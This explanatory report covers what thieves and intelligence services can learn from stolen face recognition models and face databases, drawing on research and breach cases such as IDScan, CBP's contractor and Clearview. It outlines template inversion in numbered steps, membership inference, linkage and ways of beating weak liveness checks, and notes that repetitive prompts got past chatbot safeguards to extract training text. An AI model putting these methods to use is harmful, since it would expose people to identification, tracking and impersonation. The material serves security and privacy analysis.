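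The same team also trained 16 diffusion models on random halves of CIFAR-10 and generated about a million pictures. *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that the team recovered 1,280 training pictures, about 2.6 percent of the 50,000 in the dataset. But the team found the copies by comparing the output with the training set, which a thief with only the weights could not do. The thief could generate as many pictures as the hardware allowed, without filters, but would still have to guess which ones showed real people.

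An attacker with a list of suspects has an easier task. *This Person (Probably) Exists. Identity Membership Attacks Against GAN Generated Faces* (2021) trained a face classifier on separate photographs of possible members, then counted how often each person seemed to appear among a generator's faces. People who appeared unusually often were likely to have been in its training data. This attack tests for a person without needing the photograph used in training, so it suits a watchlist better than the likelihood-ratio test does. It works best when the dataset has several pictures of each person. Other face generators seem to leak less. *Not All Similarity Is Leakage* (2026) reports that an earlier study of a generator trained on FFHQ found only limited leakage, and that results varied between face recognition systems.

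### Text that a model repeats

Language models also memorise training data. The standard test gives a model the first 50 tokens of a 100-token training passage and checks whether it produces the other 50 exactly. Early black-box attacks recovered hundreds of passages, some rare and sensitive. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that leakage grows with model size and with repetition in the training data, so an email signature copied into hundreds of messages is at more risk than a phone number that occurred once.

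Models can reveal large amounts of their training text. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) describes how researchers got Meta's Llama 3.1 70B to produce entire books almost word for word from a short opening passage. Commercial chatbots have safeguards against this, but simple repetitive prompts got earlier versions of ChatGPT to reveal training text.

A model can continue a passage correctly without having memorised it, because some text is easy to guess. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, tested OLMo 2 32B, whose training data is public, on passages from Wikipedia. When they asked for only the next ten tokens, the model completed 7.5 percent of passages it had trained on and 1.8 percent of comparable passages it had not, so about a quarter of the apparent memorisation was guesswork. An elaborate prompt can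 also make a model produce text that was not in its training data. Cooper and colleagues found one prompt that made an older Llama model produce a famous ice hockey quotation, and another that made it produce a basketball player's remark from 2026, long after its training had ended.

Their remedy resembles the likelihood-ratio test. They compare each suspected passage with N similar passages that cannot have been in the training data. If k of those are at least as probable as the suspected one, the chance of a false alarm is at most

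(k + 1) / (N + 1).

With 999 comparison passages, a suspected passage that beats them all has a false alarm risk of 1 in 1,000.

The weights help most with passages that the model would almost never produce. Anyone who has them can calculate a passage's probability by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, without waiting for the passage to appear. Cooper and colleagues found that, for books, a probability as low as 10⁻²¹ for 50 tokens could be enough to show that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised a passage. That is about 38 percent per token, which is very high for unfamiliar prose. A customer would still need around 10²¹ attempts to see the passage once. A thief could use the calculation to confirm that a document was in the training data, but only if they already had its text.

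### Face models that name nobody

Most current face recognition models compute templates instead of choosing from a fixed list of people, and they leak less because the developer removes the final layer after training. During training, that layer scores each template against every person in the training set, which may include tens of thousands of people. The finished system does not need it because it only compares templates with one another. A thief who takes the finished model therefore has no list of people to choose from and no target probability to raise.

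Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Inference Attacks Against Face Recognition Model without Classification Layers*, tested how well faces can be reconstructed from a model whose final layer has been removed. PPA, a reconstruction attack that uses the final layer, produced a face that a separate classifier matched to the intended person 25 percent of the time. Their adapted attack, which works without that layer, reached 10 percent and could not choose whose face to reconstruct. The faces it started from already scored 7.3 percent, so the search added little.

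Membership inference has held up better. Many networks contain layers that store running averages of the signals passing through them during training. Huang and colleagues found that training photographs produce signals closer to those averages than other photographs do. An attack based on this distance, which requires the model's weights, correctly classified 83 to 87 percent of an equal mix of training photographs and other photographs, and up to 97 percent when the attacker already had some of the training data.

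Those figures are average accuracies, which Carlini and colleagues warn against. If 87 percent accuracy means that the attack wrongly flags 13 percent of people who are not in the training data, a search of a million candidates would produce about 130,000 false names. The attack would be more useful for checking a short list of suspects, or for showing that a developer had used a certain collection of photographs.

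The protection also depends on which copy of the model the thief gets. A training checkpoint normally still includes the final layer. In common designs, that layer holds one list of numbers for each person in the training set, which works much like an average of that person's templates. A thief could compare a new photograph with every list, or try to reconstruct faces from the lists as one would from stolen templates.

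## What does a thief learn from a stolen face database?

A stolen face database already contains records of people, whereas a thief can recover at most a few faces from a stolen face recognition model, and only with a lot of work. How much the thief can do with the database depends on the kinds of records in it. These may include a match log, which has an entry for each time the system checked or recognised somebody.

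| Stolen record | What the thief can do | What the thief still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph without a name | Look for the same face elsewhere | A free recognition model and a gallery with names |
| Photograph with a name | Name that person in other pictures | A free recognition model |
| Face template | Compare the person with new photographs, or reconstruct the face | The model that made the template, or a stand-in for it |
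| Scan of an identity document | Read the name, address and date of birth, or forge the document | Printing equipment, for a physical forgery |
| Match log | Follow a person's movements | A name or face to go with the entries |

An identity document combines several of these, as with the licences stolen from Uber's storage. A larger case involves IDScan, a Louisiana company whose systems check driver's licences for car rental firms, cannabis shops and other businesses. In September 2026, *FBI Probes Service Selling 153M+ Drivers Licenses* (Krebs, 2026) revealed that a website called Nexus was selling scans that appeared to come from the company. Krebs found his own licence there, photographed front and back in ordinary, infrared and ultraviolet light. Document readers use the infrared and ultraviolet images to check for hidden security features. *Lawmakers Probe Data Security at ID Verification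 Firms* (Krebs, 2026) reports experts' warnings that a thief could use these images as a pattern for forgeries that fool automatic readers.

The file names included the date and time of each scan, so the collection was also a log of people's movements. Krebs asked friends and relatives for permission to look them up, and all nine whose licences he found confirmed that they had travelled on or very close to the dates shown. His mother's licence was scanned within a few seconds of his own, because they had handed them to the same car rental clerk. A thief who saw two strangers' records that close together could guess that the two people were travelling together.

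### Are templates harmless numbers?

Many operators store templates instead of photographs, partly because of privacy rules. Nobody can recognise a face by reading a template, so storing templates protects people if the thief has nothing else. It offers much less protection against a thief who also has the model that made the templates and can search them as the operator would.

Operators can't protect templates the way websites protect passwords. A website normally stores a scrambled version of each password, called a hash, then hashes whatever the user types and checks whether the two match. Changing one letter of the password changes the whole hash. Two photographs of the same face almost never produce identical templates, so their hashes wouldn't match. Mai, Cao and colleagues (2017) point out in *On the Reconstruction of Face Images from Deep Face Templates* that a system using standard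 encryption has to decrypt each template before comparing it, and the operator then has to protect the key as well. As far as they knew, almost all vendors at the time stored templates unprotected.

### Turning a template back into a face

Template inversion lets a thief see what the person behind a template looks like. The thief can also use the picture to search somebody else's gallery or try to pass as that person. Mai and colleagues attacked FaceNet, a recognition model developed at Google, in five steps:

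1. The attacker collects face photographs from public datasets. They don't need to include anyone in the stolen database. Mai and colleagues added many artificial faces made by a generator.
2. The attacker runs each photograph through the recognition model and saves the template. This takes only black-box access, which a thief may be able to get by buying the vendor's software.
3. The attacker trains a second network, the inverter, to turn each template back into its photograph. Training reduces the differences between the two pictures, both in their pixels and in the features that another network detects in them.
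4. The attacker feeds the stolen templates into the inverter.
5. The attacker runs the reconstructed faces through a recognition model and counts how many score above its threshold for the same person.

Mai and colleagues tested each reconstruction in two ways. They first compared it with the photograph used to make the stolen template, to simulate an attack on the system it was stolen from. They then compared it with a different photograph of the same person, to simulate an attack on another system running the same model. They set the match threshold so that 1 in 1,000 comparisons between different people would pass.

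| Test photographs | Accepted against the original photograph | Accepted against another photograph of the person |
|---|---|---|
| LFW (news photographs) | 95.20% | 58.05% |
| FRGC v2.0 | 73.76% | 38.39% |

The two collections had different thresholds, so the rows are not directly comparable. The false match rate is also more than 30 times the one NIST uses in its demographic tests, and a stricter system would accept fewer of these faces.

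The reconstructions worked well for identifying people. In searches of a gallery of about a thousand portraits, the right person came first 93 percent of the time, even though the gallery held a different photograph from the one used to make the template. This is easier than passing a fixed threshold, because the reconstruction only has to resemble the right person more than it resembles anyone else in the gallery. A gallery of millions would contain many more lookalikes.

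A thief who can carry out the second step can already search the templates without reconstructing any faces. Inversion is most useful when the thief has no photograph of the person to search with, or wants to use the reconstructed face against a system that runs a different model.

### Templates from an unfamiliar model

Most later attacks use a ready-made face generator. The inverter only has to convert a template into settings for the generator, which produces a realistic picture. Hatef Otroshi Shahreza and Sébastien Marcel, of the Idiap Research Institute in Switzerland, have worked on many of these attacks. Shahreza and his co-authors extended inversion to three-dimensional faces, as described in *GMoE-FTI* (Shen, Xia and colleagues, 2026). They also built an adapter that converts stolen templates into a form that an existing face generator based on Stable Diffusion can use.

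Researchers often test whether the reconstructed face also passes a recognition model other than the one that made the template. *LBFTI* (2026) aims for faces that pass both the original model and one not used to train the inverter. *CLIP-FTI* (Dai, Shen and colleagues, 2025) improved results on other models by combining the template with information about facial features from CLIP, a model that relates pictures to text. The method also produced sharper eyes, noses and mouths.

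An attack's success on another model depends heavily on the match threshold. *From Measurement to Mitigation* (2026) counts a reconstruction as a match if its cosine similarity to the real face is at least about 0.11 on a different model, the threshold at which false matches and missed matches are equally common. That threshold is reasonable for comparing attacks, but a bank would probably choose a stricter one, so the attack would succeed less often there.

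The attack is harder if the thief doesn't know which model made the stolen templates. Shen and colleagues tested Dai and colleagues' method, trained on templates from a model called ArcFace. When given templates from another model, AdaFace, the method produced faces that no longer looked like the right people.

Shen and colleagues' own system uses five inverters, each trained on templates from a different recognition model. They chose each model to represent a family of models whose templates have similar geometry. In one family, for example, every template has the same length, while in another, clearer photographs produce longer templates. A separate network estimates which of the five models' templates a stolen template most resembles and combines the inverters' outputs accordingly. On seven recognition models left out of training, the system improved the acceptance rate by an average of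 40 percent over earlier methods.

That is an improvement over methods that did badly on unfamiliar templates, but it does not mean that 40 percent of the faces passed. Shen and colleagues place six of the seven models in the same family as ArcFace and the seventh in the same family as MagFace, and ArcFace and MagFace were two of the five models used in training. The attack may therefore work on a database of unknown origin if the model that produced its templates resembles a published one. There is less reason to expect it to work against a vendor with an unusual design, unless the thief can buy that vendor's software and train an inverter on it.

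A reconstruction that passes a recognition model may not look right to a person, as Ho and colleagues found with faces recovered from classifiers. This makes little difference to a thief trying to fool an automatic gate, but it matters to one who wants to spot somebody in the street.

### One face can join separate records

A thief can use faces to connect records that share no name, number or address, which is called linkage. If someone has a dating profile under a false name and also appears in a photograph of a protest, a single stolen driver's licence with the same face could connect both to their real name and home address.

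Joining two entire databases produces many more mistakes than searching for one face. If one has N people, the other has M and the false match rate is f, the expected number of false links is roughly

N × M × f.

If the thief compared 100,000 unnamed faces with 12 million named ones at a false match rate of 3 in 100,000, the search would produce about 36 million false links, or 360 for each unnamed person. A stricter threshold would reduce that number, and so would knowing where the unnamed people live. Limiting the search to 10,000 local licences would leave about 0.3 false links per person. The thief could narrow the search further by age and sex, though people of the same age and sex are also more likely to be mistaken for each other.

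Licence scans are especially useful for linkage because they include names. Whittaker (2026), in *IDScan confirms hackers stole millions of driver's licenses during data breach*, reports that Zach Edwards, a privacy researcher who helped trace the Nexus records to IDScan, considers the breach particularly damaging because it ties together the names, addresses and photographs of millions of people.

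### Passing as someone else

A thief with a stolen or reconstructed face image can hold a printed photograph or a mask up to the camera. A thief with enough control over the device or software can instead insert the picture directly, as if the camera had just taken it. Mai and colleagues assumed that the attacker could insert the picture and would get fewer than five attempts. Their success rates therefore don't account for the difficulty of presenting a convincing fake to a real camera.

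Liveness checks are meant to confirm that a living person is in front of the camera. Some require the user to blink or turn their head, and some phones use infrared light to measure the shape of the face. A flat photograph fails a good depth check, so a stolen portrait alone should not unlock such a phone. The thief would also need a suitable mask or a way to bypass the sensor.

Checks that rely on ordinary video are weaker, because face-swapping software can make a still portrait blink and turn. They are weakest on a device the thief controls, because the thief can replace the camera's video with a prepared one. A bank that checks customers through their own phones is therefore more exposed than a border gate, where the authorities own the camera and an officer may be watching. A thief who has a licence scan also has the document that many online services ask for with a selfie.

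Liveness checks do nothing to prevent linkage, because a thief searching a gallery on their own computer doesn't have to prove that the person in the photograph is present.

### What cannot be reset

After a theft, an operator can delete the old templates, photograph people again or switch to a different recognition model. Some systems can also cancel a template and issue a new one made differently. These measures can make the stolen templates useless for direct comparison with the new ones. But the person's face is still the same, so an old photograph, or a good reconstruction from an old template, may still match the new record.

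Mai and colleagues' results give a rough idea of how little a new photograph helps. If the operator kept the same model and replaced only the photograph, the thief would face the second kind of test instead of the first. On the LFW pictures, the success rate would fall from 95 to 58 percent, whereas a password reset would make the old password useless.

A licensing authority can cancel a stolen licence number, but the portrait still shows what the holder looks like. Ageing or surgery may eventually make it harder to match. Even then, the thief still has any identifications already made, such as the real name behind an alias.

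### Exposed or stolen?

An exposed database is one that outsiders can reach, and it is stolen only if someone copies it. Companies that leave a database open often can't tell afterwards whether anyone copied it.

| Case | Contents | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| SenseNets, 2019 | Face recognition data and locations of millions of people | Left open; no confirmed theft |
| ClarityCheck, 2026 | 9,042,977 image files | Left open; no confirmed theft |
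| US border agency's contractor, 2019 | About 184,000 face image files | Confirmed theft; 19 faces found online |
| IDScan, 2026 | 153 million licences, according to the seller | Confirmed theft; number of people disputed |

The Dutch security researcher Victor Gevers found that SenseNets, a Chinese company, had left a face recognition database open. It included people's gender, nationality and ethnicity, and tracking data from various locations. The Cipher Brief's *Chinese Facial Recognition Database Inadvertently Exposed* says the database reportedly covered people's movements in Xinjiang, where the government has interned huge numbers of Uyghurs. SenseNets reportedly closed the database after the discovery. Gevers's access proved that an outsider could read the data, but not that anyone had stolen it.

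ClarityCheck is a US service that helps people check who is behind a phone number, email address or photograph. In August 2026 another researcher, Jeremiah Fowler, found 450 GB of its images open to the internet, some in folders labelled "faces" and "profiles". They showed adults, teenagers and children. Users had apparently uploaded the pictures to check on other people, so many of those pictured may never have heard of the service. The company quickly closed access. TechRadar's *Over 9 million facial recognition images leaked in major breach* reports no sign of the images for sale, but without a deeper investigation nobody can say how long they were open or whether anyone copied them.

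### The border agency's contractor

US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) was testing cameras that photographed people in moving cars at a border crossing in Anzalduas, Texas. Staff from Perceptics, a subcontractor that maintained some of the equipment, copied face pictures onto an unencrypted USB drive during visits between August 2018 and January 2019, then put them on the company's network. *Review of CBP's Major Cybersecurity Incident during a 2019 Biometric Pilot* (2020), by the inspector general of CBP's parent department, DHS, found that CBP had not known about or authorised the copying. According to an investigation by Unisys, the main contractor, Perceptics wanted the pictures to improve its system's performance.

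By May 2019 a hacker had broken into Perceptics' network and demanded 20 bitcoin. The company refused to pay, and the hacker published more than 9,000 files. CBP first announced that the breach involved up to 100,000 images and that none of the stolen data had appeared on the dark web (Newcomb, 2019, *Border Patrol Hack Shows How New Technology Makes Law Enforcement a Target*). The inspector general later counted about 184,000 face files on the network, or 100,000 without duplicates, and said CBP had found 19 of them on the dark web. Those 19 prove that face files were stolen, but the larger figures are for what was on the network during the attack, and the hacker may not have kept all of it.

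The inspector general blamed CBP for weak safeguards, including an open USB port. CBP disagreed and blamed a subcontractor that had ignored its contract, according to Nextgov's *DHS watchdog weighs in on 2019 biometrics leak* (2020). Perceptics' chief executive, John Dalton, wrote in HSToday that his company had acted within its contracts.

CBP's privacy staff judged the risk to individuals to be low, and the face pictures carried no names or other personal details. But that judgement becomes less reassuring over time, because the pictures can be linked to other data. Anyone with the pictures and a large set of stolen driver's licences could now try to name the travellers, starting with licences from southern Texas. Many attempts would probably fail because the cameras photographed people in moving cars. The network also held 105,000 licence plate images from earlier projects. Finklea (2019),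 in *Exposed Data Highlights Law Enforcement Use of Selected Technologies*, notes that CBP's plate-reader records can include the time, date and place, and sometimes show the driver and passengers.

### How many people did the IDScan breach affect?

The seller behind Nexus advertised documents on more than 170 million people in the United States and Canada, including over 153 million driver's licences, 10 million identity cards, 3 million travel documents and 579,000 medical cards. The seller claimed to have been copying new data for over a year. Krebs found that a blank search returned about 11.5 million pages with roughly 15 results each, or about 172 million records, which fits the advertised total. The number of licences grew by nearly 400,000 in a day. IDScan runs more than 21 million checks a month, or about 700,000 a day, so the seller could have been copying new scans as they came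 in.

IDScan's account is much more modest. In its first notice, on 4 September, the company said that an outsider "may have accessed and/or copied" customer information, as Smalley (2026) reported in *IDScan confirms breach after hackers offer 153 million driver's license scans*. In a filing to the state of Illinois on 17 September, it estimated that the breach affected 13 to 15 million people and dated the intruder's access from 1 April to 2 September 2026. *IDScan Breach Filing* (Gonzales, 2026) describes a filing that gives 13 million. Whittaker points out that IDScan has not explained how it reached its estimate. The company also said it had not seen the complete stolen set because full access required payment.

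Part of the gap could come from counting scans instead of people, since someone who visits the same shop every week may have many scans. But 153 million licence scans of 15 million people would mean an average of about ten each. Krebs's search also suggests that the company's figure is too low. The United States has more than 200 million licensed drivers, so if the breach affected 15 million people, it should have affected about one in a random group of a dozen or so drivers. Krebs asked just over a dozen friends and relatives and found nine. They were not a random sample, because many had rented cars and some had travelled together, but nine is still far more than one.

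It is harder to tell how long the break-in lasted. Krebs's scan dated from June 2025, ten months before IDScan says the intruder got in, which seems to support the seller. But Krebs also found that IDScan keeps all records by default, so an intruder who arrived in April 2026 could have copied older scans.

Nexus went offline soon after Krebs's first article, though its operators may still have the data. In November six members of Congress wrote to IDScan and four other identity-checking companies about their security. They were worried about fraud, and also warned that foreign adversaries can increasingly "infer Americans' behavior through commercial data linked to government credentials" (Smalley, 2026, *Lawmakers warn ID verification companies to bolster security after September hack*).

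## What is a face dataset worth to an intelligence service?

An intelligence service spends much of its time finding out who people are, and a face can identify someone whose passport carries a false name. A stolen face dataset could help a service expose foreign intelligence officers travelling under an alias, learn whom a rival is watching, find sources, dissidents and soldiers, choose people to recruit or coerce, and train better face recognition models. The public evidence for these uses is uneven. Much of it comes from unnamed officials, and some of the best-known cases involve fingerprints and written files more than faces.

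### One face under two names

An undercover officer could once enter a country as an engineer and return later under another name. This is dangerous if the border post stores faces, because the officer's face stays tied to the name on the first passport. If the officer returns under a different name, border officials can match the face and see that at least one of the names is probably false. *Hard target espionage in the information era* (Cunliffe, 2021) quotes an American intelligence officer who calls this problem "one and done".

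A country can search its own border records for the same face under different names without stealing anything. Stolen records let it extend that search to other countries. If an officer visits one country as Smith and another as Jones, neither country's records look odd on their own, but a service that holds both sets can match the faces. A stolen driver's licence or staff portrait is even more useful because it may supply the officer's real name.

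The danger depends on what the border authorities are looking for. In leaked documents that Cunliffe cites, the CIA rated Europe's border systems a "minimal identity threat" because European countries used them mainly for immigration and policing. Russia and China give higher priority to finding foreign spies. Neither country takes biometrics when issuing diplomatic visas, but border staff may take them from diplomats they pull aside for further checks.

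The killing of Mahmoud al-Mabhouh, a Palestinian militant, in Dubai in 2010 is the usual example of an undercover team exposed by images. The assassins wore disguises, but Cunliffe writes that cameras in the city's luxury hotels quickly revealed their movements. Biometric Update's *Western nations not as focused on offensive/defensive use of face biometrics*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal article, describes them as agents of Israel's Mossad and reports that investigators could identify the team at every stage. The exposure came too late to save al-Mabhouh. Neither account involves a stolen dataset, so the case is better evidence that cameras can ruin aliases than that stolen face data can.

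### The personnel office theft

In 2015 the US government disclosed that hackers had stolen files on 21.5 million current and former officials, their spouses and job applicants from the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which keeps records on federal employees. According to Foreign Policy's *China Used Stolen Data to Expose CIA Operatives in Africa and Europe*, the files included fingerprints and details of health, finances, homes and jobs. Some also contained background investigations for security clearances, which can cover a person's mental health, sexual history and relatives abroad. Foreign Policy's list does not include photographs.

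The CIA keeps its own personnel records, so its officers were not in the stolen files. Cunliffe cites the writer Gordon Corera's point that a rival could check an embassy's staff against the files and suspect anyone missing from them. If an embassy had 200 American staff and 185 were in the files, the rival would have 15 people to investigate. Some would not be CIA officers, such as diplomats who joined after the theft. But the rival could photograph all 15 and look for their faces at borders for the rest of their careers.

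In August 2015, Bennett and Hennigan reported in the Los Angeles Times article *China and Russia are Using Hacked Data to Target US Spies* that foreign intelligence services were already cross-indexing stolen clearance applications, airline records and medical insurance forms. They also reported that this had compromised at least one secret network of American engineers and scientists who gave technical help to undercover officers. The Washington Times (2015) notes that these claims came from two anonymous officials, and that the US government had not formally blamed China or Russia for the thefts from OPM, the insurer Anthem or United Airlines.

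One senior US counterintelligence official, William Evanina, said on the record that Russia and China were "absolutely" using the hacked data, according to IAPP's *Russia, China allegedly using data to blow covers*. Bennett told PBS that officials also suspected a state because data from a large breach had never appeared for sale. That is weak evidence, since a thief can sell data privately or keep it.

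In a later, more detailed account in Foreign Policy, three former US officials said that around 2013, Chinese intelligence began quickly identifying undercover CIA officers who flew into Africa and Europe, sometimes as soon as they passed through passport control. Former intelligence officials also said China had hacked biometric data from Bangkok's international airport. CIA officials thought Chinese analysts had probably found the officers by combining stolen datasets. The CIA declined to comment, and the Chinese embassy did not respond.

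The account is plausible, and its timing fits a former counterintelligence executive's statement that US officials had known of the OPM break-in since 2012. But the officials inferred the method from its results, and none described a particular officer identified by face. Another possible explanation is that a Chinese investigation exposed some officers by exploiting a flaw, from 2010 to about 2012, in the online system the CIA used to communicate with its agents.

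### Ten million travellers

Searching for undercover officers by face alone produces a great many mistakes. Suppose a service compares ten million travellers with a gallery of 20,000 suspected officers:

10,000,000 × 20,000 = 200 billion comparisons.

At a false match rate of one in a million, the search produces 200,000 false matches, or one for every 50 travellers. At one in a billion, it produces 200. If 100 of the travellers are on the list and the system recognises all of them, about one match in 2,000 is correct at the looser setting and one in three at the stricter one.

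The computing is easy by comparison. ROC, an American vendor, reports that its software searched 12 million faces in 1.45 seconds in NIST's tests. At that speed, 200 billion comparisons would take less than seven hours.

Current systems can work at either setting if the photographs are good. ROC's results for matching visa photographs with border photographs are for a false match rate of one in a million. NIST's demographic tests use a much looser rate, 3 in 100,000, which would give six million false matches here. Stricter rates matter in NIST's tests of large galleries, where a system that raised a false alarm in only 1 percent of searches of 12 million faces would have a false match rate of about one in a billion. IDEMIA Public Security (2026), another vendor, says it ranked first in NIST's latest search of a gallery that size and that its errors on visa and border photographs have fallen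 by more than 40 percent since its 2025 entry.

Those results come from fairly well-controlled photographs. A service may have only a street picture of a suspected officer, or a portrait from 20 years ago. At a threshold strict enough to allow only one false match in a billion, it would probably miss many of the people it wanted to find. Repeating the search does little to rule out false matches, because a traveller who looks like an officer is likely to match on every trip.

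Other records can remove most of the false matches. In the following example, which uses invented percentages, each check wrongly discards a tenth of the real officers but a much larger share of the strangers.

| Check | Strangers left | Officers left |
|---|---|---|
| Face match at one in a million | 200,000 | 100 |
| Age and sex fit the suspected officer | 50,000 | 90 |
| Travel fits the officer's known postings | 1,000 | 81 |
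| Claimed job has little history behind it | 20 | 73 |

The service is left with 93 people, of whom 73 are officers. The age and sex check removes only three quarters of the strangers because lookalikes tend to be the same age and sex. The travel and employment checks remove more, because looking like an officer doesn't make a stranger more likely to share the officer's history. In practice the checks would overlap, so the list would shrink less.

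Airline records are particularly useful because they show where people went. Cunliffe reports that David Aitel, a former NSA officer, suggested a rival could compare the flight records stolen from United Airlines with the OPM files to find people who travelled to and from CIA headquarters.

The list of suspects is valuable too. Without one, a service would have to compare all ten million travellers with each other to find a face that appears under two names. That makes almost 50 trillion pairs, which would produce about 50,000 false matches even at a false match rate of one in a billion.

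### Whom is a rival watching?

A service that stole a rival's watchlist gallery could learn which of its own people the rival suspects. This search is much easier than the search for undercover travellers. Checking 200 officers against a gallery of 20,000 faces would take four million comparisons and, at a false match rate of one in a million, produce about four false matches. The service would also have excellent photographs of its own staff. A face recognition model trained on a watchlist can sometimes leak it, but the gallery contains the faces themselves.

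A thief could learn even more from search logs. If a log records each photograph that investigators searched for, along with the date and the user, the thief can see when an investigation began and which office is running it. With that information, a suspect could flee before an arrest, and an intelligence service could stop using an agent whom its rival had noticed.

The 2020 theft from Clearview AI came close to this. Clearview, a New York company, had copied more than three billion photographs from the public internet and sold police forces the ability to search them. Computer Weekly's *Clearview hack fuels debate over facial recognition* reports that an intruder obtained its customer list, including how many accounts each customer had and how many searches they had run. Clearview said the intruder had not reached its servers or the police's search histories, according to Biometric Update's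 *Controversial biometrics firm reports facial recognition client list breached*. If that is true, the intruder did not learn whom the police were searching for.

BuzzFeed News soon published findings from internal Clearview documents supplied by an unnamed source. People at 2,228 organisations had run nearly 500,000 searches. The documents listed almost 280 accounts at US Customs and Border Protection and linked immigration agents' searches to particular offices, including one in El Paso. New York City police officers had run more than 11,000 searches. Clearview's lawyer said the information contained "numerous inaccuracies", though BuzzFeed News had authenticated the logs.

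A later list, apparently drawn largely from the 2020 breach, gave reporters another way to test the records. Biometric Update's *Thousands of face biometrics searches without oversight enabled by Clearview market strategy* reports that 335 organisations confirmed using Clearview, 210 denied it and 1,161 did not reply. Some denials may have been honest mistakes, because many organisations had not known their employees were using it.

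A foreign service could use such a list to decide which offices to hack or which employees to approach. But there is no public evidence that a foreign service took the list, and no documented case of a service using a stolen gallery or search log to learn whom a rival was watching.

### Finding sources and dissidents

Once a service has a picture of a person's face, it can look for them wherever it has cameras. In the Chinese city of Guiyang, police have pictures of every resident and can match faces from street cameras against them. Cunliffe quotes one of the system's designers saying it can trace a person's movements back a week and identify the people they often meet. If a service recognises a foreign intelligence officer in such a city, it can also look for the people the officer meets, who may be the officer's sources.

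In 2017 a hotel camera recorded a meeting between Kim Jong Un's half-brother and a suspected American spy. Assassins killed the half-brother days later. The case shows that a camera can record a secret meeting, but Biometric Update's short account gives no evidence that the killers saw the video or chose the half-brother because of it.

Stolen foreign data is most useful to a government looking for people outside its own records, such as exiles who have changed their names. Evanina told Foreign Policy that China collects personal data in bulk partly to track dissidents around the world. He was a US official describing a rival, and the article gives no example of a dissident whom China found through stolen face data.

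### What the Taliban inherited

The biometric records left in Afghanistan provide the strongest public evidence of an armed group trying to find people this way. Foreign governments and aid agencies had funded databases of Afghan soldiers, officials and citizens for two decades. When the Taliban took Kabul in August 2021, they gained control of some of these systems, though accounts differ on which ones.

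| Records | Contents | Taliban access |
|---|---|---|
| US military's handheld scanners | Several thousand or more people per device, some listed with the US agency they worked for | Taliban seized some devices |
| Main military and police biometric database | 8.5 million records | Erased, according to a Pentagon engineer |
| Army and police payroll | More than 700,000 people, with relatives and home districts | Disputed |
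| Supreme Court payroll | Judges' biometrics, addresses and car details | Judges believe so; unconfirmed |
| Government employees' records | Faces, irises and fingerprints of 420,000 people | Apparently inherited |

The Intercept first reported the seizure of the scanners, known as HIIDE, citing a US special operations official and three former military personnel. The devices gave only limited access to the US military's biometric data because most of it was on remote servers, according to Biometric Update's *Greater threats identified for Afghanistan's highly detailed biometric databases*. A few thousand records stored on the devices could still be enough to search a town for people who had worked with the Americans.

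The payroll system held more dangerous information, but the Taliban may never have got into it. A UN employee told Human Rights Watch that the Taliban had "unfettered access to every government system". But a former government adviser said technical staff had told him that they lost access a week before Kabul fell, and that they believed the US had removed the servers. Human Rights Watch reported both accounts in *New Evidence that Biometric Data Systems Imperil Afghans* but could not confirm either.

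Even if the payroll system worked, it might not have had the scans. *U.S.-built databases, biometric data a potential tool of the Taliban* (Bajak, 2021) describes the system as retrieving faces, irises and fingerprints from a separate database. William Graves, a Pentagon engineer, told Bajak that the US had erased the main biometric database before the withdrawal. The Pentagon had an interest in saying so, but Graves's statement is more specific than most claims that the Taliban had the data.

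There is better evidence that the Taliban tried to use biometrics. A former military commander told Human Rights Watch that the Taliban held him for 12 days in November 2021, took his fingerprints and scanned his eyes with a HIIDE device. They said they would kill him if it showed he had been in the military, but the scan found no match. He had also seen Taliban fighters at checkpoints comparing people with lists of names and photographs of former soldiers and police.

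Judges in hiding described two further cases. Taliban members went to the home of one judge's mother, whose address the judge believed was only in the court's payroll system. Another judge's fingerprints reportedly exposed his occupation at a passport office, but that account came from a Telegram group. Human Rights Watch concluded that the Taliban may have used the data in some cases. Biometric Update's *Evidence of Taliban attempting biometric searches leaves data access unclear* casts more doubt on whether they had the records at all.

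There is a similar gap in what is known about earlier killings. Afghan journalists reported in 2016 and 2017 that Taliban fighters had stopped buses, scanned the passengers and killed those they identified as members of the security forces. Privacy International's *Afghanistan* notes that nobody knows where the fighters got the data they used.

Foreign intelligence services might have wanted these records too. John Woodward, a former CIA officer who helped start the Pentagon's biometric programme, told Bajak that Pakistan's intelligence service would like to know who had worked for the Americans. He was predicting Pakistan's interest and did not report that it had obtained any records.

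Afghanistan's national identity system has continued to grow under the Taliban. The country had issued 18.3 million electronic identity cards by October 2026, according to McConvey (2026), in *Afghanistan issues 18.3M digital IDs as returnees face documentation barriers*. The system was designed to hold each person's photograph, fingerprints, iris scans, ethnicity, religion and profession. Kimery (2026), in *RAND warns security biometrics, digital ID can become tools for targeting*, reports a proposal to require security agencies to justify their need for such technology before acquiring it.

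### Recruitment, coercion and impersonation

An intelligence service can learn little from a face alone about whether somebody would agree to spy, but the files attached to it can reveal debts, an illness or a relative in another country. Evanina said that combined records could show who had financial or medical troubles. A service could then use the face to recognise one of these people at an airport.

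*Foreign Policy* reports several approaches that US officials thought might have relied on stolen records. Around 2012, Chinese and Russian operatives approached the spouses of a few officials whose sensitive work should have been hard to discover. In one case, Chinese operatives followed an official's wife from the airport when she accompanied a school trip to China, and tried to entrap her. This account comes from one unnamed former counterintelligence executive. The operatives seem to have known who she was in advance, but they could have learned this from a visa application or an informant.

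Douglas Wise, a former deputy director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, spoke on the record about a related fear that China could have used the OPM files to prepare applicants who would pass US agencies' checks. The files showed what the agencies looked for when they hired people. Wise said the agencies changed their screening in response. The change is evidence that they took the risk seriously, but not that China had sent such applicants.

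China makes similar accusations against foreign services. In August 2025 its Ministry of State Security warned that foreign agencies had stolen face data from important targets, forged the information to obtain classified material and entered sensitive workplaces. *MSS warns of foreign espionage risks from facial data theft* (Chen, 2025) reported the warning in the state-run Global Times. The ministry gave no country, victim or date, so outsiders cannot check the cases. The claim is technically plausible, because a thief can use a stolen picture, or one reconstructed from a template, against a weak face check. But the ministry wants citizens to guard their data, which gives it a reason to make the threat sound serious.

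### Faces as training data

A service may also lack photographs of the people it wants to recognise, and training its model on more faces from that population could reduce recognition errors.

Stolen identity records are often poor material for training a face recognition model, because a licence database may have only one or two pictures of each person. Border records are better because they can pair a visa portrait with pictures from several crossings. Public photographs may be easier to get than either.

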